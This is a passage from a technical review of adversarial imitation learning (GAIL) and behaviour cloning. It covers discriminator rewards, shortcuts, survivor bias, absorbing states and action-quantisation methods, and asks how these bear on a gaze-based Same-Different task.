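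The training data contained roughly 70,000 fixations, close to the Same-Different study's total of about 73,000. So neither using a grid nor training on a dataset of this size is enough to make GAIL or BC fail.

But the result does not show that the Same-Different grids were fine enough, because they are far coarser. Assigning a fixation to a cell moved it by at most 1.75 degrees of visual angle, compared with an average of about 21 degrees at one metre on the Same-Different grid with 12 viewpoints. The gaze model's task was also easier, because it used a flat photograph and required no answer. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the finer grid or the record of earlier looks explains the different results.

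## How GAIL's learned reward goes wrong

The gaze study shows that GAIL can learn from human recordings on a grid. But GAIL uses the recordings only to train the discriminator, whose output, D, determines the learner's reward. If D is the same whether the learner acts well or badly, the reward is also the same, and the learner cannot learn from the demonstrations, however good they are.

### What an ideal discriminator learns

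Let p_E(s, a) and p_π(s, a) be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, each scaled to add up to 1. If the discriminator trains on equally many samples from each, a pair of state and action contributes

−p_E ln D − p_π ln(1 − D)

to its loss. This is smallest where the derivative with respect to D is zero. There p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), so

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit, ln(D/(1 − D)), which is the network's output before it is converted to a probability. For the ideal D, the logit is ln(p_E/p_π). It is zero for a state-action pair that the expert and learner visit equally often, and it rises by 0.693 each time the expert's frequency doubles relative to the learner's.

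Putting the ideal D back into the loss shows what GAIL minimises. If m = (p_E + p_π)/2, then D = p_E/2m and 1 − D = p_π/2m. The average loss per sample is then

ln 2 − ½ Σ p_E ln(p_E/m) − ½ Σ p_π ln(p_π/m) = ln 2 − JS(p_E, p_π),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two measures are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when they have no pair in common. An ideal discriminator therefore has a loss of 0.693 if the learner imitates perfectly, and a loss of 0 if the learner never does anything the expert does.

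A discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for everything also has a loss of 0.693, so the loss alone cannot show whether imitation has succeeded.

### When expert and learner never overlap

Suppose people walk in any direction, while the learner can only move in multiples of 45 degrees. The recordings contain headings such as 37.2 and 91.6 degrees, but almost never an exact multiple of 45. If the discriminator receives the exact headings, the ideal discriminator outputs D = 0 for everything the learner does, so the reward is always −ln(1 − 0) = 0.

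The reward is then flat. If the person walked at 44 degrees, a learner that walks at 45 gets the same reward as one that walks the opposite way. The divergence is ln 2 for every policy, so no change in behaviour reduces it.

Real discriminators are less sharp, because a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input. A discriminator might give D = 0.01 to a good heading and 0.001 to a bad one. The rewards would then be about 0.010 and 0.001, a difference that training noise can easily hide. Some methods use the logit as the reward, which gives −4.6 and −6.9 and keeps the difference large. However, the learner can avoid negative rewards by ending the episode.

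*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) tested a flat reward on simulated robot arms. People steered the arm through 100 demonstrations of each task. The researchers then replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every human frame and 0 to every learner frame. In a block-lifting task, the learner reached about half the reward of the researchers' best method. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, it learned nothing.

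The partial success came from an algorithm that also trained on the human recordings, where the reward was still 1. This let the learner find out which actions led towards the states people had visited. PPO trains only on the learner's own recent steps, where every reward would be 0.

Rounding the human headings to multiples of 45 degrees would remove this difference. In the Same-Different task, assigning fixations to viewpoints removes the corresponding difference in positions, provided the demonstration images also come from the simulator. If they came from the video glasses, the discriminator could identify human samples by their image quality.

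### Shortcuts

Image quality is an example of a shortcut, a trait that is irrelevant to the task but separates the expert's samples from the learner's. Żołna and colleagues explain why the discriminator relies more on shortcuts as training goes on. At first the learner is clumsy, so the discriminator can distinguish it from the expert by its behaviour. As the learner improves, its behaviour looks more like the expert's, and the discriminator relies more on other differences. The learner may then get a low reward even when it does the task well.

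One experiment added two extra blocks to the lifting task. The discriminator memorised where the blocks had started in all 100 demonstrations and used this to identify human episodes. The learner had no control over where the blocks started, so it could not make its episodes look human. On 25 human demonstrations left out of training, the discriminator's output fell below 0.5, meaning it classified them as the learner's.

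To check this explanation, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations. GAIL then did much better, as expected if the starting positions had been the shortcut.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its data, is the usual remedy for memorisation but is not enough here, because the discriminator must detect where the blocks are to reward the learner for lifting one. In a version of GAIL that also ended successful episodes early, randomly distorting the images raised the best score from about 5 to about 30 out of 200.

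Żołna and colleagues' own method also trains the discriminator not to distinguish between the first ten frames of human and learner episodes. Neither the human nor the learner has done anything useful by then, so any difference in those frames is irrelevant to the task. The score rose to about 180 with this change and the distorted images, but was only about 10 without the distortions.

The same idea suggests a test for the Same-Different task. A researcher could train a discriminator on only the first image of each episode, which the learner sees before it chooses where to look. If the discriminator can distinguish human trials from simulated ones, it must be using something the learner does not control, such as which pairs of objects appear. Solbach and Tsotsos report no such test.

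Even without an obvious shortcut, GAIL trains its discriminator to label the learner's successes as non-expert behaviour. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm this does in BabyAI, a grid world where the learner follows written instructions. They used the true task reward to remove successful learner episodes from the discriminator's training data, and changed nothing else. The table shows success rates with an eighth of the demonstrations that BC needs to master each task.

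| Task | BC | GAIL | GAIL with successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 90.8% | 86.6% | 99.5% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 95.9% | 90.4% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 77.9% | 80.8% | 93.1% |

This shows that the labels were a major cause of GAIL's failures in BabyAI. In the Same-Different task, the conflict would exist from the start, because a learner that guesses is right half the time. An ideal discriminator could still give a useful reward if it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

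### A discriminator that cannot see the answer

In the Same-Different runs, the discriminator received images but no actions. According to Unity, this setting encourages the learner to visit the same states as the expert, possibly using different actions, and is more likely to be stable when the demonstrations are imperfect.

Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input is reasonable when the images show whether the learner succeeded, as when the task is to open a door. But in the Same-Different task, the answers "same" and "different" are actions, and either one ends the episode. If two learners see the same images and give opposite answers, the discriminator receives identical inputs and has to give both learners the same reward.

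GAIL could therefore teach the learner where to look, but not what to answer. This is an inference from Unity's description and the settings Solbach and Tsotsos list, and no experiment has tested it. The inference would be wrong if the answer left some trace in the images. If the task reward was switched on, it would also show the learner which answers were right.

If the discriminator could recognise right answers, the reward would provide a clear signal that is now missing. People are right 93.8% of the time, and a learner that guesses is right 50% of the time. The ideal D would therefore be 0.938/(0.938 + 0.5) = 0.65 for a right answer and 0.062/(0.062 + 0.5) = 0.11 for a wrong one, giving rewards of 1.06 and 0.12.

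Turning on the action input would not be enough to produce this signal. Like the learner, the discriminator would also need a memory of the other object, or images that show both. Żołna and colleagues gave their BabyAI discriminator a memory because putting a ball next to a key can leave the same final scene as putting the key next to the ball.

They also created clear examples of failure by pairing the learner's episodes with the wrong instructions, and trained the discriminator to reject these pairs. Combined with a second discriminator that recognised unfinished episodes, this achieved success rates of 96.5% to 98.9% with a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations BC needs. A Same-Different version could pair the looks from a human trial with the opposite answer, so that the discriminator would have to learn what makes an answer wrong.

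### A nearly flat reward in a tabletop game

Sohm and colleagues examined the reward inside a GAIL system for Klask, a game in which two players move pegs with magnets under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Their dataset, KlaskTron-IL, has three tiers:

| Tier | Source | Time steps | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People playing through the robot for 27 minutes | 80,591 | 111 |
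| 2 | Tier 1 with mirror images added | 322,364 | 444 |
| 3 | A PPO policy playing itself in the simulator | 5,000,000 | 34,649 |

Sohm and colleagues first trained BC on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of Tier 3, with five runs at each size. With more data, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the clone explained rose from 44% to 67%, but its results in play stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. This is what one would expect from compounding error, although they did not isolate the effect of having an opponent. The gap is also fairly small, since a clone trained on the human data scored about 0.1 goals per episode.

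BC was more useful as a starting point for PPO. When PPO received a reward only for goals scored and conceded, starting from BC cut the share of episodes that ended with the player's own peg in the goal from 34% to 13%. Two of the five runs with a random start did very badly, but none that started from BC did. Starting from BC also made episodes longer, which was the only statistically clear difference with five runs. When PPO had a more detailed reward, starting from BC made no detectable difference.

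GAIL played poorly and mostly drifted towards the centre of the board. To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took moments from the expert's play and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output, D, was always higher when the peg was closer to the ball. But the logit only ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. With the reward −ln(1 − D), the agent would receive 0.693 per step at the worst distance and 0.739 at the best.

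Sohm and colleagues present the test as a description of what the discriminator responds to. They do not conclude that an overly flat reward made GAIL fail, because the learner and the expert also had different action ranges. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while GAIL could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator might therefore have separated the two by speed alone.

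The training figures make the speed explanation doubtful, at least in its simple form. A discriminator that used speed should have been right nearly every time, with a loss close to 0. The actual discriminator was only 55–60% accurate, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Since the learner was clearly not playing like the expert, the discriminator must have missed most of the difference. One possible reason is that Sohm and colleagues stopped training it whenever it recognised more than 75% of the learner's samples. This kept training stable, but may have prevented the discriminator from learning enough.

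GAIL beat BC when the two played each other, scoring about 1.36 goals for every goal it conceded. But it could move its peg several times faster, so its win isn't clear evidence of better imitation.

Sohm and colleagues do not state which demonstrations GAIL used. It probably learned from synthetic data, because they give the expert's range as 0.2 metres per second, which is also the limit on the PPO policy that produced Tier 3. If so, GAIL's failure is not evidence about human demonstrations, even though the dataset includes some.

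### How human demonstrations changed the best settings

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared over 50 design choices for GAIL and related methods by training more than 500,000 agents. Two of the simulated tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both people and trained programs. A main finding was that several choices that worked best for one kind of demonstration were not the best for the other.

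The human demonstrations also varied in length, because people stopped when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps. The learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps, so the learner could not match the human data exactly, however well it learned. People also paused to think, so "do nothing" was sometimes the most common action in a state even though a rarer action was the useful one.

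With human data, the discriminator benefited more from regularisation and worked better with fewer hidden units and a lower learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise than demonstrations from trained programs do.

Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped with human data, whereas showing them helped in most tasks with synthetic data. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed to finish in a fixed number of steps, so its individual actions looked wrong even when the movement was right. By this reasoning, Solbach and Tsotsos had a good reason to hide the actions, but in their task this also hid the answer from the discriminator.

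With human data, the usual GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), did better than the logit of D, which was the best reward with synthetic data. The usual reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded, while the logit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. If the learner has to spend 10% of its time in a state that people never visited, this adds ½ · 0.1 · ln 2 ≈ 0.035 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence but makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite.

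Orsini and colleagues think a bounded penalty helps when some differences from the expert are unavoidable, because the learner can accept a few mismatches and imitate the rest. However, the bound also makes the reward flat when nothing matches, so it helps only if the learner's behaviour overlaps enough with the expert's. They offer these explanations as hypotheses, and two tasks are too few to show that they hold for human data in general.

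Chirra and colleagues have since looked for better reward formulas automatically. They had a language model propose formulas, trained a policy with each one, and kept those that brought the learner closest to the expert. After 200 candidates, the best was

r = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the logit. This formula gives much less reward for poor imitation. Chirra and colleagues found that a logit around −2 was typical of nearly random behaviour. GAIL still gives such behaviour a reward of 0.127, which is 18% of what it gives at a logit of 0. The new formula gives 0.002, less than 1% of its own reward at 0.

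The new formula raised the learner's score by 12.5% compared with GAIL on the game used for the search, and did better on average on games and physics tasks that the search had not used. But all the experts were PPO policies, so these results do not show whether the formula works better with human demonstrations. The formula also never gives a negative reward.

### Survivor bias

If every step earns a positive reward, the learner has a reason to keep the episode going. This is survivor bias. At D = 0.5, each step earns 0.693. With a discount of 0.99, an episode that never ends is worth

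0.693 / (1 − 0.99) = 69.3.

A Same-Different learner that answers after 90 looks, about as many as a person takes, collects about 41.3 in learned reward, while one that answers after 6 looks collects 4.1. The task reward for a right answer is 1. Taking one more look just before answering adds 0.693 in learned reward and reduces the task reward by at most 0.01, because it delays that reward by one step. The extra look increases the total reward as long as D, the discriminator's output, is above about 0.01.

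Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the learner can benefit from going in circles even when the discriminator recognises the detour. Suppose the expert always starts at place 0, steps to place 1 and answers. The learner steps to place 1, goes back to place 0, returns to place 1 and then answers. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it. The ideal rewards for the expert's two actions are 0.693 for the step forward and 1.099 for the answer, so with a discount of 0.99 the totals are:

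- direct route: 0.693 + 0.99 · 1.099 = 1.78
- detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² · 0.693 + 0.99³ · 1.099 = 2.44

The detour yields more reward because the learner is rewarded twice for the same correct step. This is consistent with the proof that GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence because, as Orsini and colleagues note, the link between these rewards and their divergences assumes that all episodes have the same length.

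Survivor bias can also make GAIL look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so the learner received no information from the demonstrations. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than BC, because it learned to stay upright.

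Unity warns that survivor bias can conflict with tasks where the learner should reach a goal and end the episode quickly. For these tasks it strongly recommends a weak GAIL reward combined with a task reward for success. Solbach and Tsotsos used a strength of 1.0 and a discount of 0.99. The toolkit allows a separate discount for the GAIL reward, so both settings affect how much the learner gains from never answering:

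| Strength of GAIL reward | Discount of GAIL reward | Value of never answering, at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

Even with the strength reduced to 0.1, never answering is worth almost seven times as much as a right answer. Lowering both settings makes a right answer worth more than never answering. However, one extra look still earns 0.069 against a penalty of 0.01, so the learner may take longer than it needs to. A learner that can only guess would still gain by not answering, because its average task reward is 0.

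It is unclear whether this happened in the Same-Different runs. If the GAIL run that Solbach and Tsotsos show reached 2.5 million episodes within the limit of 100 million steps, its episodes averaged at most 40 steps, so the learner was not looking forever. But the 2.5 million may be a count of steps, in which case it does not show how often the learner answered. The average episode length, which training software normally records, would settle the question.

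GAIL learners do not always prolong their episodes. In the Klask experiment, GAIL's games against itself lasted an average of 104 steps out of a possible 250, compared with 147 for BC. Either PPO had not learned to exploit the constant part of the reward, or it could not keep the game going.

### Rewarding the end of an episode

A reward that is always negative has the opposite bias, because the learner can avoid further negative reward by ending the episode. ln D is always negative, and the logit is often negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner. Chirra and colleagues think this bias is why both rewards did badly on their simple video games. A Same-Different learner with such a reward would do best to guess immediately.

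Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a correction that removes the bias in either direction. GAIL normally gives a reward of 0 for all the time after an episode ends. They instead add an artificial "absorbing" state, which the learner enters at the end and never leaves. They add it to the demonstrations too, and mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise it. The discriminator then learns a reward r_a for this state, and ending the episode is worth

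γ · r_a / (1 − γ)

on top of the reward for the final action.

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including the absorbing state, a learner that answers after 90 looks gets a reward of 41.3 before the episode ends and 28.0 afterwards. The total of 69.3 is the same as for never answering, so the learner no longer gains by waiting. If people always finish and the learner rarely does, D rises in the absorbing state. At D = 0.9 there, ending the episode is worth about 228, which gives the learner a strong reason to answer.

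Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction with human demonstrations. People wearing virtual reality headsets steered a simulated robot arm to reach for a block or push it next to another. With the usual GAIL reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. The people controlled the learner's own arm, so GAIL failed here without the large difference in movement that Solbach and Tsotsos blame. However, the published algorithm also uses the logit as its reward, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the absorbing state.

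Orsini and colleagues tested the effect of the absorbing state separately, on five tasks where longer episodes usually mean better performance. The −ln(1 − D) reward did much better than the others without the absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when the state was added. This suggests that much of the reward's earlier success came from its bias towards long episodes rather than from imitation.

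Żołna and colleagues avoided survivor bias in BabyAI by giving a single reward at the end, based on the whole episode. They also let the learner end an episode with a "done" action, which they added to the end of every demonstration. Without this action, their method's success rate on the task of putting one object next to another fell from 99.6% to 15.9%.

Unity's list of GAIL settings has no option for an absorbing state, so a researcher would have to add one to the toolkit. In the Same-Different task, an absorbing state could encourage the learner to answer, but it would not help the learner answer correctly. The learner would enter the same state whether it answered "same" or "different", so a discriminator that does not receive actions as input would reward both answers equally.

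## Making the demonstrations and the learner comparable

A better reward formula or an absorbing state does not help if the learner cannot do what the demonstrations show. Researchers have tried to reduce this mismatch by changing how they record people, which actions the learner can take, and how much of each recording it has to copy.

### Recording people at the learner's own controls

The surest way to avoid a faulty conversion is to have people do the task inside the simulator, using the learner's own actions. The learner can then repeat every recorded step with the same effect.

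*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tasks built around this idea, in which a small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat square. The robot has 18 discrete actions instead of the usual continuous controls, so that a person can demonstrate on an ordinary keyboard. Each action combines a movement (forward, back or none), a turn (left, right or none) and a gripper command (close or open). The learner sees images much like those the person saw.

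Under these conditions both methods work fairly well. Toyer and colleagues trained each learner on ten human demonstrations per task and scored it from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstration. They then changed the scene without providing new demonstrations:

| Test scene | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Objects moved slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
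| Block shapes changed | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Block colours changed | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Objects placed at random | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The top row shows that human demonstrations and a short list of actions are not enough to make BC or GAIL fail. Two precautions probably helped. Every episode had a fixed length, so GAIL could not gain reward by prolonging it. For BC, Toyer and colleagues also deleted the steps in which the person pressed nothing, because the clone otherwise got stuck doing nothing.

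The bottom row shows that the learners learned little about the task. In one task, the robot drove through much the same forward arc wherever it started. But all the demonstrations began from a single arrangement of objects. The Same-Different recordings cover many pairs of objects and angles, so this problem should be milder there.

In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) used the same approach on a far larger scale. They paid people online to steer a virtual robot through scans of real homes and find an object such as a chair. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, tilt its camera 30 degrees, or stop. The participants produced 80,000 demonstrations, averaging 243 steps each. The table gives success rates in homes the learners had not seen.

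| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| BC on 70,000 human demonstrations | 35.4% |
| Best reinforcement learning agent | 34.6% |
| BC on shortest paths | 4.4% |
| People | 93.7% |

The shortest paths came from a program that already knew where the object was. They used only actions available to the learner and always reached the goal, but they were nearly useless as demonstrations because the program never had to search. This is another example of the imitation gap, and it shows that a learner may be unable to learn from a demonstration even when it can perform every action in it. The human demonstrators had less information than the learner, which also received depth readings and its own position, but this caused no obvious harm.

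A harder Habitat-Web task required the robot to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. Reinforcement learning never succeeded, while BC on 9,500 human demonstrations succeeded 17.5% of the time when the objects were in new places. Demonstrations can therefore help where trial and error fails, at least when they use the learner's own observations and actions. This is relevant to the larger Same-Different grids, where PPO alone did no better than guessing. But the Habitat-Web learners also had a network with memory and about twelve times as many demonstrations as Solbach and Tsotsos used.

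Ramrakhya and colleagues also gave their learners some protection against simply repeating the last action by giving extra weight to steps where the person changed action. The weight was the total number of steps divided by the number of changes, so if people change action on a quarter of the steps, each change counts four times. In the Same-Different data, people switched objects on about 37 of every 92 looks, so applying the same rule to those switches would give each a weight of about 2.5.

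Demonstrations recorded in a simulator can include eye tracking. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) contains 117 hours of people playing 20 video games, with 8 million actions and the players' gaze throughout. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) explains that the game pauses at every frame until the player presses a key, so time spent thinking does not add idle steps to the recording. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) trains models on these recordings to predict which of 18 joystick actions a player will take.

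A Same-Different version would be easy to build. A volunteer at a screen would pick a viewpoint and an object, see exactly the image the learner would see, and eventually press a key for "same" or "different". Nobody would have to round a position or recover a missing answer, although the memory problem would remain. The experiment would also measure how well people can do the task with only six viewpoints, which nobody has done.

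None of these studies directly measured how much this would improve on converted recordings, because none tried both on the same task. The nearest evidence comes from robotics, where researchers have compared ways of giving a demonstration. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), volunteers either moved a robot's arm by hand or steered it remotely, with virtual reality equipment or a three-dimensional mouse. Policies trained on the hand-guided demonstrations were best at opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but worse at a pushing task that needed strong force.

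*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) likewise found hand guidance the easiest method in general, though a joystick did very well for simple grasps from above. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), volunteers found the three-dimensional mouse about twice as laborious as hand guidance, and their hand-guided movements were smoother and shorter. But during hand guidance, the force of the person's own hands made the robot's force readings useless for training, so the best interface depends on which recorded data the learner needs.

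### How the controls change people's behaviour

People move differently through a simulator than through a room. *A Review of the Potential of Virtual Walking Techniques for Gait Rehabilitation* describes experiments in which people using a joystick moved at an almost constant speed, while people who really walked adjusted their speed easily. Joystick users also did worse in a virtual maze than people who walked on the spot or really walked. Turning with the joystick seems to be part of the problem, because people who turned their bodies and used the joystick only to move did about as well as those who really walked.

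People can use even a familiar control differently in a simulator. In *Powered wheelchair simulator development*, people did the same three tasks in a real powered wheelchair and a simulated one. They made significantly more joystick movements in the simulator on two of the tasks, with a median of 8.4 extra movements when using a lift. The difference was not significant on the third task, going through a door.

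Success rates can hide such changes. According to *Designing for Wayfinding in VR*, people find their way to a goal about as well in virtual reality as in real surroundings, but their visual attention differs. This matters for a dataset that records only where people looked. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* argues for recording people in a real room with tracking equipment because the results will be closer to everyday behaviour.

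The change in behaviour is a drawback for a study of natural human vision, but it may help a learner that only has to answer correctly, because a person restricted to six viewpoints has to find a strategy that works with them.

### Fitting the actions to the demonstrations

A researcher who already has recordings can change the learner's list of actions instead. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) introduces one such method, AQuaDem. A network takes the current state and outputs K candidate actions, all resembling what people did in similar states. The learner then chooses one of them.

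The difficulty lies in training the network to propose several different actions when each recorded step contains only one. If Ψₖ(s) is the k-th candidate in state s and a is the action the person took, AQuaDem minimises the average of

−ln Σₖ exp(−‖Ψₖ(s) − a‖² / T)

over the demonstrations. The sum is dominated by whichever candidate is closest to a, so this is a "soft minimum" of the distances. One good candidate is enough for a low loss, and the others are free to cover what people did on other occasions. The temperature T controls how free they are. With K = 1 the formula is the ordinary squared error of BC, apart from a constant factor.

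Suppose people at a crossroads go right, (1, 0), half the time and up, (0, 1), the other half. Squared-error BC learns the average, (0.5, 0.5), a diagonal that nobody took. AQuaDem with two candidate actions can learn both directions if T is small enough. At T = 0.01, its loss is almost exactly 0 if one candidate points right and the other up, and 49.3 if both point along the diagonal, so the candidates separate. At T = 10, the loss is −0.60 for separate candidates and −0.64 for two diagonals, so AQuaDem learns the diagonal, as BC does.

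Dadashi and colleagues show this in a simple grid world with continuous movement. The demonstrator starts in the bottom left corner by going either right or up, and later moves diagonally. BC produces diagonal moves even near the start, while AQuaDem recovers the separate moves to the right and up. But when the temperature is very low, only one candidate has to be close to the recorded action. The rest are unconstrained, and some point in directions the demonstrator never took.

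For imitation, Dadashi and colleagues combined these candidates with GAIL and called the result AQuaGAIL. They tested it on four tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, including the door and hammer tasks, where Orsini and colleagues had found that human data changed GAIL's best settings. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The hand has at least 24 controls, so even two values per control would give nearly 17 million combinations. In related experiments on the same tasks, AQuaDem worked best with ten candidates.

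AQuaGAIL did about as well as people on three of the four tasks and beat both GAIL and BC. On the fourth, moving a ball to a target, 25 demonstrations were too few for any of the methods. The states AQuaGAIL visited were closer to the human ones on all four tasks. However, AQuaGAIL and GAIL used different reinforcement learning algorithms, because AQuaGAIL's algorithm compares a short list of actions and cannot run on the continuous actions GAIL uses. The improvement over GAIL may therefore come partly from the algorithm.

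A further experiment used a simulated desk and allowed two, three or five values for each of five robot controls, which gives 32, 243 or 3,125 possible actions. Reinforcement learning with a task reward got worse as the number of values grew, and the coarsest version roughly matched AQuaDem. Similarly, PPO solved only the coarsest of the Same-Different grids. A finer set of actions reduces rounding but makes the search harder. AQuaDem tries to avoid this trade-off by keeping its few actions close to those the human demonstrators took.

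The people in these tests controlled the simulated hand directly, so the recordings contained actions the learner could perform. AQuaDem made it easier to choose between those actions, but it did not have to correct for differences between the demonstrator's body and the learner's.

For the Same-Different task, the equivalent would be to put the six viewpoints where people most often stood. This would reduce the average shift in position, but it might leave out the viewpoint that PPO relied on, from which both objects are visible, because people who remember one object do not need to see both at once. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the best policy may be impossible with the actions that remain. Cao and Xie's warning about learned quantisers also applies, because actions fitted to the demonstrations may be poor in states the demonstrations do not cover.

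### Action tokens in robot policies

Since 2025, much of the work on learned action sets has concerned robot policies built on large models of images and language. Many of these models output one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so controlling a robot arm requires tokens that represent movements.

The simplest vocabulary divides the range of each control into bins and uses one token per control per time step. *TokenPB* (2026) explains that this works badly when a robot acts many times a second, because consecutive actions are then nearly identical and a model can achieve a low loss just by copying its most recent token. Lee's drone policy failed in much the same way.

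*FAST* (2025) avoids most of this repetition by encoding a whole stretch of movement at once. It rescales the actions, then applies a discrete cosine transform to each control, which rewrites a sequence as a mixture of slow and fast waves. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. Finally, it uses byte-pair encoding, a text compression method, to give each common combination of these numbers a single token.

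Suppose a control rises steadily through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the usual scaling, the transform gives 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02, which become 5, −2, 0 and 0 after multiplying by 10 and rounding. Reversing the steps returns 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. The four original numbers are now encoded as two nonzero numbers and two zeros, with an error of about 0.02. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but leave more nonzero numbers to encode.

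FAST uses the same set of waves for every robot and learns only the compression from data, while later methods learn more of the encoding. *FASTer* (2025) learns lists of typical movement patterns, picks the closest one, then encodes the remaining difference with further patterns. It reports a better balance between accuracy and encoding length than other encodings in tests on four real robots and four simulated environments. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its encoding to keep physically similar movements close together. Other policies don't use action tokens. Diffusion and flow models turn random noise directly into continuous actions, as *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) notes.

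All of these methods make it easier for a network to express a movement that the robot can already carry out. They would be of little use on a grid of six viewpoints, because the simulator could still place the learner only at those six. To benefit from them, a researcher would have to return to the continuous room, where a learner trained with PPO alone often gave no answer.

### Matching states instead of actions

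If the expert's actions have no equivalent among the learner's, the learner can try to pass through the same states instead. In state-only versions of GAIL, the discriminator usually takes two consecutive states, s and s′, as input instead of a state and an action. The reward is then −ln(1 − D(s, s′)).

This removes the need for action labels, but a pair of consecutive states can still reveal the action. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, tested this problem in two grid worlds with four kinds of agent. The first moves one square up, down, left or right, the second moves like a chess king, the third moves like a knight, and the fourth always jumps two squares along one axis and up to two along the other. They used trained programs as experts and paired each kind of expert with each kind of learner, giving 16 pairs.

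In eight of the pairs, the expert and the learner had no moves in common. When the discriminator was given consecutive states, the success rate for these pairs never exceeded 5%. A king always moves to a neighbouring square and a knight never does, so the discriminator can tell them apart from a single move, however sensible the knight's route is.

Żołna and colleagues got much better results by showing the discriminator pairs of states that were further apart in time. After three moves, a knight and an agent that moves one square at a time could both be two squares to the right and one up from their starting squares. The discriminator then has to judge the learner by where it is heading rather than by its individual moves. Showing the discriminator one state at a time also worked, but needed more demonstrations when the whole map was visible, probably because it memorised the maps.

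These learners also received a task reward for reaching the goal, and every method did worse without it. Combining the usual GAIL reward with the task reward generally made training fail. Żołna and colleagues suspected survivor bias, though they didn't use that term, and subtracted a typical value from the GAIL reward to counter it.

Judging by Unity's description, the discriminator in Solbach and Tsotsos's GAIL runs probably received single observations. If so, they avoided the most damaging choice in this study, and differences between human steps and the learner's steps are a less likely cause of failure.

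### Weighting demonstrations by feasibility

State-only imitation assumes that the learner can reach the expert's states by some route. When it can't, trying to follow the expert may do more harm than good. For example, a robot arm that can only move up and down over a shelf may hit the books if it copies an arm that reaches round the side.

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, define a change of state as feasible if the learner has at least one action that produces it. Checking this directly would require an accurate model of which action leads where. Instead, they let the learner practise following each demonstration from its starting state, with a penalty for the distance between its own state sₜ and the demonstrated state sₜᴰ. The weight of a demonstration is then

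w = exp((−Σₜ γᵗ ‖sₜ − sₜᴰ‖ − C) / σ),

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls and C is normally the best total any demonstration achieved. Suppose the learner's totals for three demonstrations are −0.2, −0.5 and −2.0, and σ is 0.5. The weights are 1, 0.55 and 0.03. Training then draws 63% of its samples from the first demonstration, 35% from the second and 2% from the third.

In simulated tests, most demonstrations came from bodies very unlike the learner's. A swimming figure, for example, had 100 demonstrations from similar bodies and 1,000 from dissimilar ones. The weighted method had the highest average score on all four main tasks, but on two of them its lead over an earlier feasibility method was not statistically significant (p = 0.12 and p = 0.19). The evidence is stronger for a robot arm placing a book on a shelf. The weighted method succeeded significantly more often than the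 alternatives, although only 5 of the 48 demonstrations came from an arm with the learner's restricted movement.

Cao and colleagues chose these mixtures so that imitating everything would fail. The tests therefore show that weighting can find a useful minority of demonstrations, but not how often real datasets contain one. The formula also gives each demonstration a single weight, so one impossible movement can rule out an otherwise useful recording. And because C is the best total in the dataset, the best demonstration always gets a weight of 1, even if the learner cannot come close to following it.

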